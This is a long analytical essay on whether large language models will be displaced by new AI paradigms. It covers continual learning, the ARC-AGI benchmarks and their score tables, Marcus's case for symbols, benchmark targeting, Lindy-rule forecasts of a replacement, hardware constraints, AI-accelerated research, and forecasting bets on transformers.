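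Newer methods try to write an individual's information into the weights. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* points to Doc-to-LoRA, which the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced in February 2026. LoRA keeps a model's original weights fixed and adds a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank-8 correction requires storing about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Normally a developer has to train the correction. Doc-to-LoRA uses a second network to predict the result of that training, so it can turn a document into a correction almost at once. But storing a document is easier than acquiring a skill over months of practice.

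The best evidence would come from following one deployed system with a fixed starting model through a few hundred similar jobs, and comparing the last jobs with the first. The usual measurements do not make this comparison. METR's agents start every attempt afresh, so they cannot benefit from earlier ones. OpenAI's agents became much more successful at internal research tasks between March and October 2026, but the company also released new models in that time, and the figures do not separate the effect of better models from the effect of practice on the job.

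Patel agrees with Sutton that LLMs lack something important. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he rejected the common explanation that LLMs aren't more widely used because companies adopt new technology slowly, and wrote that the models lack the abilities most jobs require. He quoted Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who pointed out that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately. Patel still expected general intelligence within a decade or two. He differs from Sutton mainly in thinking that an LLM could be the starting point for general intelligence.

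### Adding to LLMs or abandoning them

Byrnes gives the most careful argument that an LLM cannot learn this way through its text. When a person learns a subject over several months, the connections in their brain change millions of times. A model imitating that learner would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes while its own weights stayed fixed.

Byrnes illustrates this with an experiment that he says nobody has done. Researchers would train an LLM on text with all linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. Each time the model produces a token, it has only a fixed number of layers in which to build up these ideas, and for the next token it has to start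 again from the same unfamiliar text. He argues that writing notes would not help, because the notes would just be more unfamiliar text. A human student's notes are useful to her because her brain has changed while she was learning. If she could send them back to herself before the course, she would still need weeks to learn the subject.

The best reply in the discussion is that the model does not have to start from nothing each time. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation suited to itself. As it processes that explanation, it stores keys and values that represent the new idea, which its early layers can use when processing later tokens. These keys and values then do much the same job as changed weights. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write effective explanations of this kind, and to try another when one fails. The commenter who made this argument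 conceded that current models are bad at this and that the process might be very inefficient.

Hybrid models make it even harder to distinguish context from weights. Gated DeltaNet updates its table using a rule that is mathematically one step of the same kind of error correction that trains a network's weights. So a model that uses it adjusts something very like weights as it reads, although each table is small and developers normally clear it for each new conversation.

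Byrnes is probably right that text alone is a poor way to acquire a deep new subject. As evidence, he notes that LLMs do best with concepts from their training data and have not invented useful new ones in mathematics. The proposed Navier–Stokes proof does not settle this, since a proof can be new without introducing a new concept. But his argument is about models with fixed weights, so it does not rule out a system that keeps collecting experience and training an LLM on it. Byrnes doubts that this would work either, but he left the question outside his argument and would credit any success to the retraining program instead of to imitation.

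When Sequoia asked Javed whether Oak Lab's algorithms could give LLMs continual learning without catastrophic forgetting, he said "absolutely", a more favorable view of LLMs than Sutton's rhetoric would suggest. Developers would have to train a new model from scratch, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. Javed had no objection to pretraining, as long as learning continued afterwards. A new model that began by predicting tokens in a large body of text would still be an LLM, so Sutton could be right about what LLMs lack without LLMs being displaced. Silver's superlearner would displace them if it worked, because it would not be trained on that text.

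## The argument that language models fail on unfamiliar problems

Sutton objects that LLMs stop learning once customers start using them. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, is more concerned with how much experience a system needs before it can do something new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. As Krakauer summarises the point, enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. For example, a program that has stored the answers to last year's exam will get full marks on it but may fail this year's. Chollet concluded that high scores on familiar tests are weak evidence of intelligence. This applies to LLMs, whose training data includes many exam papers.

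His measure, much simplified, is an average over tasks that a system learns to do equally well:

intelligence = average of [generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task departs from what the system has met before. Suppose two programs with almost no prior knowledge learn the same card game to the same standard, one after 20 games and the other after 20,000. By this measure the first is about a thousand times as intelligent at card games. Chollet defined these quantities using the shortest computer programs that produce a given result. No general method can find such programs, so nobody can calculate the measure exactly. He offered the puzzles as a practical substitute.

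### Three generations of puzzles

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

In the first pair of an invented example, a black three-by-three grid has one blue cell in the top left corner, and in the result the whole top row is blue. In the second, a red cell in the bottom right corner fills the right-hand column. The third pair starts with one cell of each colour. The blue cell fills its row, the red cell fills its column, and the cell where they cross is blue. The test is a five-by-five grid with two blue cells and one red. Most people would soon see that blue fills rows, red fills columns and blue covers red. The solver must get all 25 cells right, and with ten colours there are 10²⁵ possible answers, so random guessing is hopeless. The next puzzle has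 a different rule, but all the rules draw only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

ARC-AGI-1 is the original collection from 2019. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format but uses rules that interact or depend on context. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to try the controls to learn what they do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan how to get there. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs.

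*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the foundation that runs the tests, gives human results for the first two. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two solved it, so a task could be included even if eight out of ten people failed it. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 people and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level, which excludes everyone who got stuck.

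Chollet noted, in a comment reposted by Willison (2024), that models took four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) then reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI released a different version of o3 in 2025, which scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Most of the later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list that seems to show each model's best setup for ARC-AGI-3. The standard scores for November come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had given a slightly lower figure for Claude Fable 5.2, 79%, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

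| Test | Date | System | Score | Score on an adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | |
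| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best models at launch | under 1% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79–81% | 97.7% |

### Remembering between moves

The two ARC-AGI-3 columns differ in how much of its reasoning a model keeps between actions. The standard setup keeps only the notes the model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning after each action. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long.

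OpenAI argued for the second arrangement in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but not simple puzzle games. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids settings specific to one company so that comparisons are fair. ARC Prize has published both kinds of score since September.

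For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort. It scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, but at least 96.7% on the adapted one, even with the effort set to "none". On games it solved in both setups, it used about half as many tokens in the adapted one.

The standard setup is better for comparing companies. The adapted one seems fair for finding out whether an LLM can master an unfamiliar game, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago and nothing in the setup gives away the rules. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard setup. Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% aren't comparable because they come from different setups, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. On the standard setup alone, the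 record still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months.

Engineers can raise a model's score by writing software with particular games in mind. In one case from ARC Prize's technical report, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a game by itself and 97.1% with a program developed at Duke University, so much of the credit for the higher score belongs to the programmers. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the program.

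When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet guessed that a leading model would need about a year to master it, depending on how hard developers tried. It took six months. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI. His foundation had also expected AI to need more actions than people even on games it could solve, but on the adapted setup Astra needed 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

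The result is strong evidence against the claim that LLMs cannot adapt to anything new. It is weaker evidence that they are intelligent by Chollet's 2019 measure, because counting actions captures only the experience gained inside the game. His formula also counts prior knowledge against a system, and Astra had already been trained on a vast amount of data. But the human players had decades of life experience, and nobody knows how much that experience or Astra's training helps in a maze with guards.

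### Marcus and the case for symbols

Gary Marcus has been making a related argument since the 1990s, when he trained small networks to copy binary numbers. He used only even numbers, which end in 0. Given 0111, such a network answers 0110. Every correct answer in training ended in 0, so the network lowered its error by always putting 0 last. A person sees that the rule is "copy" and applies it to any digit. Today's LLMs copy odd numbers without trouble, but Marcus could reply that they were trained on plenty of them.

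In his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Gary Marcus argued that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but are unreliable on others, and that making them bigger would not fix this. He wanted developers to combine them with systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He has since backed some of his doubts with bets.

The title was wrong as a forecast of progress, but a narrower version of the claim held up better. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, developers increased pretraining enormously and gained five percentage points on ARC-AGI-1. The large gain came with o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length. On this test, at least, Marcus was right that bigger networks alone were not enough, although the improvement came from training the same networks further.

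Marcus's claim that LLMs fail on unfamiliar problems also described them well until about 2024. It is now much harder to defend in its general form, because the best models do well on games they have never seen. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the result impressive and said the key question was how robust the ability is.

Marcus felt strongly vindicated by the news that Astra builds and manipulates symbolic models, although he stressed that the extent of this ability is unknown. During the games, Astra wrote notes in a kind of algebra of its own. ARC Prize gives examples such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position, load and direction. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had also translated its tasks into algebraic notation in July. Marcus was right that symbolic models of a situation are useful for this sort of problem. But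 he had expected engineers to supply the symbolic machinery, and on the standard setup Astra had no program that manipulated symbols for it. A network trained on tokens invented the notation and used it. If that is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the term also covers a person doing algebra on paper.

The case for a real hybrid is stronger when the model can run code. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra execute programs. For one maze game, Astra wrote a route finder, then programs for combat and moving guards, and checked their predictions against what happened in the game. An ordinary computer carried out the rules in these programs exactly, which is close to what Marcus has in mind, except that the LLM wrote them.

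*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that uses no neural networks and searches for short rules that reproduce the example grids. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a few thousandths of a cent per task. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The neural system had scored about 24% on the private tasks the year before. The combined result supports Marcus's view that neural networks and rule search complement each other, but it is far below the results of systems in which an LLM writes and tests the programs.

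Astra's games also count against Belova and colleagues' argument that LLMs reason deeply only where people have already worked out exact concepts, since nobody had written down such concepts for these games. However, the games have exact rules to discover, which many parts of medicine and law may lack.

Marcus's remaining prediction is that Astra will have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and will do best where a program can check the answer. This has held up so far. For example, the evaluations that models designed for METR were useless. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, "will solve extremely hard problems" but struggles to work out what its user wants.

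### Learning from few examples

LLMs are still very inefficient learners in pretraining. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the age of 13. An LLM trained on 30 trillion tokens, at about three quarters of a word each, processes 22.5 trillion words, or 225,000 times as many. The child also learns by seeing and doing, but counting that experience could not plausibly close the gap.

Part of the inefficiency comes from what developers train the network to do. For *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only about 1,000 puzzles. Like an LLM, it learned by predicting tokens, but it also had a list of numbers for each puzzle to represent that puzzle's rule. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December 2026 a model with 76 million parameters,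 also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is close to Claude Opus 4.5's score a year earlier, though on a different set of tasks.

So transformers trained on next-token prediction don't need trillions of examples to learn a narrow subject. But Vakde's model can only solve ARC puzzles, which people can solve without first practising on a thousand of them. He also points out that the training puzzles contain every concept the test requires.

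How much this inefficient learning matters depends on the task. It is no great obstacle where data is plentiful, because a company pays for pretraining once and can then copy the model as often as it likes. It is a more serious problem for a disease with thirty known patients, where the model would have to learn from the material it is given during the task. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the best LLMs can now do this quickly, at least in simple environments. Like the inefficiency of chain of thought, inefficient learning is better evidence that LLMs will be displaced than that they are insufficient for general intelligence, because a system that learned as much from a thousandth of the data would have an obvious advantage.

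### When a test becomes a target

Models at first scored close to zero on each of the three ARC tests. Each test then became well known, and within a few years or months the best scores were above 95%. The models may have become generally better at new problems, or developers may have trained them on problems of this type.

There is good evidence that some developers have prepared their models for particular benchmarks. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC software encodes colours as digits. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that a model's reasoning matched these digits to the right colours although nobody had given it the code, so its training data probably included ARC material. Krakauer notes that laboratories optimise their models against known benchmarks, a feedback loop that psychologists' tests of people do not have.

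Success on one ARC test has also carried over poorly to the next. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Even if the adapted setup tripled the ARC-AGI-3 score, the gap would still be about 69 percentage points. ARC Prize lists a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, at 81.7% and 2.55%. Some drop was to be expected, because ARC-AGI-3 requires exploration and memory, which ARC-AGI-2 does not.

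Other measures of ability give mixed results. Pixel Magazine notes that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, despite Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3. But Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks put Astra clearly first. Dhar and colleagues found that older models with higher ARC scores did not reliably get higher user ratings or perform better on practical tasks, though user ratings may also reflect a model's charm.

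Memorised answers cannot explain the scores, because ARC Prize keeps the test puzzles hidden. Practice on similar puzzles could explain them. Such practice is legitimate, but it is unclear whether it also makes models better at other kinds of problems.

The low first scores are also less informative than they look. ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can do and current models cannot, so a new ARC test would start with low scores even if models were improving steadily at everything.

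The 2026 competition was a partly fair test, since the puzzles were hidden but every entrant knew their format in advance. Entrants had to work offline on limited hardware. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the puzzles were hidden. Yi-Chia Chen's winning system scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes a system built on an open LLM. With four graphics cards and twelve hours, it scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. With one card and nine hours, it scored 75.56% on the leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, where its agents tested guesses about each game and recorded the confirmed rules in files. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, but credits the scores to many complementary choices of design and training.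 Because entrants could make such choices with the format in mind, a high score partly reflects the work of the people who built the system for the contest.

A better experiment would use several domains and keep both the task formats and the answers secret. After developers had frozen their models' weights, examiners would write new tasks, such as translating an invented language, running an unfamiliar simulated machine, applying the laws of an imaginary country and playing a new ARC-style game. They would choose the tasks without checking which ones models fail, use each task once, and give every model the same limit on computation and the same number of attempts. People would take the same tests. ARC Prize paid its participants $115 for a 90-minute session, so testing 500 people for one session each would cost about $57,500 before bonuses.

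If models have become generally good at new problems, they should do about as well against people in the other domains as in the ARC-style game. If the gains came from targeted training, the models should beat most people at the game but do much worse than people in the other domains. Including both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would help, because their standard scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 55 points, and practice on puzzles could not easily explain a similar improvement in the other domains. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of inventing new ideas, in the first quarter of 2027. Its first scores could not settle whether models have become generally good at new problems if the designers again select tasks that current models fail.

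## How soon a replacement could arrive

LLMs will stay in use, despite their weaknesses, until something better exists. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how long a replacement might take to arrive. He was answering people who say that general intelligence requires a new paradigm and is therefore too far away to worry about.

Alexander relied on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably last. Transformers and LLMs were nine years old, so his middle estimate for an equally important invention was nine more years. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving within three. For an invention as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, his middle estimate was sixteen years, with a 25% chance of arrival within about five.

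### The age rule

Alexander gives no formula, but a simple one reproduces his figures. Suppose that today is equally likely to fall at any point in a method's life. The fraction of that life already over, f, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A method that is t years old has a total life of t/f years, and it will end within the next s years if f is at least t/(t + s). The chance of that is

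P = 1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s)

With t = 9, the chance is 25% at three years, 50% at nine years, and 90% at 81 years.

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, so in December 2026 it is about nine and a half years old. January 2030, the end of LeCun's range, is 3.1 years away:

3.1 / (9.5 + 3.1) ≈ 25%

The rule gives about a 10% chance of a replacement by January 2028, the start of LeCun's range. On the day he spoke at Davos, it would have given a 40% chance of one within five years. That figure has fallen because nearly two of those years have passed without a replacement.

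The rule doesn't account for what researchers are doing, and its result depends heavily on the start date. The chance of a comparable invention by January 2030 is 44% if we count from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but about 16% if we count from 2010. LeCun wants to replace more than the transformer but keep deep learning, so 2017 is a reasonable start date, though not the only one.

The rule also depends on today being an ordinary moment. The next discovery could take longer because the easy ones come first, but Alexander argues that growing fields also attract more researchers, and that the two effects usually cancel out. Since AI research has grown unusually fast, he expects the next paradigm sooner than the rule implies.

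The bigger problem for LeCun's prediction is that the 25% is the chance that a comparable invention appears, and LLMs could survive one. Chain of thought made them more useful, and hybrid models have so far combined linear layers with attention rather than replacing it. Even an invention that could replace LLMs would take time to do so.

### How long earlier replacements took

Three earlier changes give an idea of the delay.

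| Old method | New method | Invention | First clear win | General adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical translation | Neural translation | 2014 | 2016 | 2016–2017 |
| Recurrent networks for language | Transformers | 2017 | 2017 | 2019–2020 |
| Convolutional networks for images | Vision transformers | 2020 | 2020–2021 | About 2023, still partial |

Statistical translation programs worked from counts of how often phrases in one language matched phrases in another. In 2014, Sutskever and two colleagues at Google showed that one neural network could translate whole sentences, as did a group in Montreal that included Bengio. Neural systems won several language pairs at the field's annual competition in 2016. That November, Google switched eight languages in Google Translate to a neural network, and many more followed in 2017.

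That network was recurrent, meaning it read words in order and carried forward a running summary. Seven months later, the transformer paper reported better translations than any recurrent system had produced. Google began using BERT, a transformer, in its search engine in October 2019. In 2020 Google Translate adopted a transformer to read the original sentence but kept a recurrent network to write the translation because it ran faster.

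Vision transformers have only partly replaced convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. In October 2020, Google researchers reported that a vision transformer matched or slightly beat the best convolutional networks. By about 2023, vision transformers were the usual image encoders for LLMs that accept pictures. But a 2022 convolutional redesign called ConvNeXt had caught up on the standard tests, and many phones and cameras still use convolutional networks.

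General adoption therefore took about two to three years from invention, and longer where the old method kept improving. These cases cannot test the age rule, because all three old methods lost ground, while backpropagation, the standard way of training networks, has lasted four decades without a successor. The three cases do show how much the rule's estimate depends on the starting date. The recurrent design in Google Translate dated from 1997, so in November 2016 the rule would have given only a 3% chance of a comparable invention within seven months.

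If a replacement for LLMs took as long to spread, it would have to exist by some time between January 2027 and January 2028 to meet LeCun's last date. Under the rule, the chance that a new invention arrives is about 1% by the first of those dates and 10% by the second. So if something does displace LLMs on his timetable, researchers have probably already proposed it. LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022, and it has not yet clearly beaten leading LLMs on a task that both can do. The three successors in the table each had such a win within about two years.

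The delay could also be longer this time. Google could replace the network behind its translation page without users having to change anything, because the new network did the same job and learned from the same kind of data. A world model does a different job and needs different data, so companies would have to find new uses for it as well as install it.

### What slows a switch

A good idea can fail because it runs badly on the computers people have. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best one. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at multiplying large matrices. Networks with many layers became practical only after researchers began using video-game graphics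 chips in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker thinks specialised chips make this problem worse. Capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips optimised for matrix multiplication. She estimated that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. A company that started one today would finish between December 2028 and December 2029, just before LeCun's deadline. Chip makers also need a use that will last more than three years, so they have little reason to build for an approach with no customers yet.

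*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to transformers and warns that chips tuned to them could hold back text diffusion. But LLaDA, a text diffusion model, already runs on transformer layers. JEPAs can too, so LeCun can't easily blame the chips if JEPAs fail. Sutton has more reason to worry, because graphics chips get their efficiency from processing many examples at once, while an agent that learns from a single stream of experience gets them one at a time. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for future chips before those chips are widely available, which would also help create a market for the chips. Oak Lab may have to do this for the 20-watt agent it wants.

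Testing a new design properly is also expensive. The original vision transformer did worse than convolutional networks when trained on the usual collection of about a million images, and beat them only after training on about 300 million. Anyone who had tested it only on the smaller collection would have dropped it. Other designs do well in small tests and disappoint in large ones, so a laboratory cannot be sure about a design without a full-scale run, which requires machines it could have used for its next product.

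Laboratories have little reason to take that risk while the old method keeps producing better models. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of model capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Alexander expects the leading laboratories to avoid new paradigms as long as this progress continues, and Sutskever, who believes the age of scaling is over, has not yet persuaded them to stop scaling.

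### Ready computers and new laboratories

If progress did stop, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try the alternatives they already know about. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he attributes most of that delay to scaling up, and the computers now exist. This is a good reason to expect a shorter delay than in the past, but a few months still seems optimistic. Google needed about two years to put neural translation into a product, even though it already had large data centres.

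AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, which are already working on alternatives to LLMs, have each raised about $1 billion. That would rent about 46,000 Nvidia H100 chips for a year at $2.50 an hour each. This is more than half the capacity of the largest AI data centre in August 2024, so either company could afford a serious test of its ideas. But it is only about 0.3% of the world's AI computing capacity at the start of 2026, and the companies also have to pay their staff. If either found a clearly better approach, the companies that now sell LLMs would be best placed to scale it up quickly.

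### Language models doing AI research

LLMs could speed up the arrival of their own replacement, since they already do much of the work of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. An amended filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing put the share above 90% in September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The filing also reported that engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. For the second quarter, Anthropic had reported eight times the 2024 level and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Engineers are very unlikely to have become almost six times as productive in three months, so these figures are a better measure of code volume than of progress in research.

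Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work Claude leads is more useful. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March. Claude took part in more than 90% of the research but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace comes from an 11-week study and concerns well-defined tasks. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It adds in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence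 Anthropic redacted was open to several interpretations.

If all AI research ran at twice its old speed from now on, the 3.1 years to January 2030 would count as 6.2, and the age rule would put the chance of a comparable invention by then at 39% instead of 25%. If the acceleration compounds, even 39% is too low. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR measured how fast one company was improving its LLMs, and finding a replacement for them may depend on different skills.

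*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested one of those skills, the ability to choose good experiments. A model or a human expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them on a single H100 for up to 40 hours. If the expert needed 20 hours to reach a given score and the model needed 10, the model had a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 against the best human attempt at each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

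Jaffe and Sherburn had an LLM classify 540 of the models' submissions. None contained a component that was new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either: 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified one. Nobody is likely to invent a successor to the transformer in 40 hours on one chip. TasteVal also supplies the problem and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

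*IdeaTaste* (2026) comes closer to measuring the choice of a research direction. It compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the work of human research communities. The models matched the communities' ideas at only 18% of the human level. They could find the right topics but seldom the concrete approaches. A low matching score is weak evidence by itself, because a real breakthrough would not match other people's papers. More worryingly, when experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, the AI proposals whose ideas matched no human paper did worst.

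LLMs may not need to have the original idea, however. JEPA, Oak and many other proposals already exist, and they mostly lack years of testing and engineering. Anthropic describes a project in which people chose an AI safety problem, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and Claude agents designed all the experiments. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in about a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so laboratories would still have to pay for large tests.

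The models are also becoming very good at making unusual code run fast, which could remove part of Hooker's hardware lottery. When Anthropic asked its Claude models to speed up a program that trains a small model, Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. With such help, a small team could give a neglected design a fairer trial on existing chips than capsule networks got.

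LLMs may therefore help produce their own successor. Anthropic says progress could stall until someone finds an architecture to replace the transformer, though it considers a stall unlikely. If Anthropic's models then did most of the work of finding and testing that architecture, LLMs could go out of use by LeCun's date because they were better at research than he expected.

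## Bets and forecasts already on record

The age rule gives a 25% chance of an invention comparable to the transformer by January 2030. Other people have given odds on similar questions, some with money or reputation at stake. The first of these bets is due in less than four weeks.

### Frankle against Rush

In 2022 the computer scientists Jonathan Frankle of Harvard and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the record on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one would, and Rush bet against it. Manifold reproduces the proposition.

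Rush explained his side to the Stanford linguist Chris Potts in an October 2022 interview (Potts 2022, *Podcast episode*). He had been impressed by S4, a state-space model and a forerunner of Mamba. He had also just written a talk on how transformers had changed over five years, and had concluded that at least their core structure had not changed in any important way. He wanted to believe that a researcher with a small budget could still invent something radically new.

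Even so, he told Potts, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Very large models take years of planning, so he thought developers would avoid major changes even if a better design existed. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

His pessimism looks justified, although state-space models and their relatives have done better than a lost bet would suggest. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists five recent projects that mix attention with recurrent layers, and Olmo Hybrid is a sixth. But these networks kept some attention, as did all eleven of the leading open-weight models that Tan and colleagues examined in September 2026. Frankle should win on any ordinary reading of "Transformer-like". The main uncertainty is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the layer designs of their best models secret, and the one-sentence proposition doesn't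 specify how to settle the bet in that case.

The bet's terms don't specify how to treat mixed designs either. A trader on Manifold reported asking Rush about mixtures of experts, and Rush said they count as transformers if the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about Jamba, an early hybrid, but there is no clear answer on the page. When Potts asked about diffusion, Rush said he would have to talk to Frankle.

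### Why one forecast said 98% and another 64%

Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), a question posed by will_aldred and elifland, is about almost the same claim as the wager, on the same date. Its forecast rose from 72% in October 2024 to 98% a year later. Manifold's market on the wager stood at 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Doubt about how hybrids would be classified could explain some of this gap. If Manifold's traders agreed with Metaculus about the technology and worried only about the wording, they would have to assign a 35% chance to a disputed design taking the lead and then being ruled not "Transformer-like", since 0.98 × 0.65 is about 0.64. That seems too high. A 25% chance that a hybrid would lead most benchmarks is generous, given where hybrids stood in spring 2026. Combined with even odds that Frankle and Rush would rule it not "Transformer-like",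 that would lower 98% to about 86%, which explains 12 of the 34 points.

The number of participants can't directly explain the rest, because Metaculus had only 19 forecasters and Manifold had 129 traders. The two sites produce their figures differently. Metaculus takes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so a few doubters hardly affect it. Manifold's price moves only when somebody spends play money. In April 2026, a trader who was sure Frankle would win could have bought shares at 64 that would pay 100 the following January, a gain of 56%. Few people did, and the market had gained only three traders in the eight months since August.

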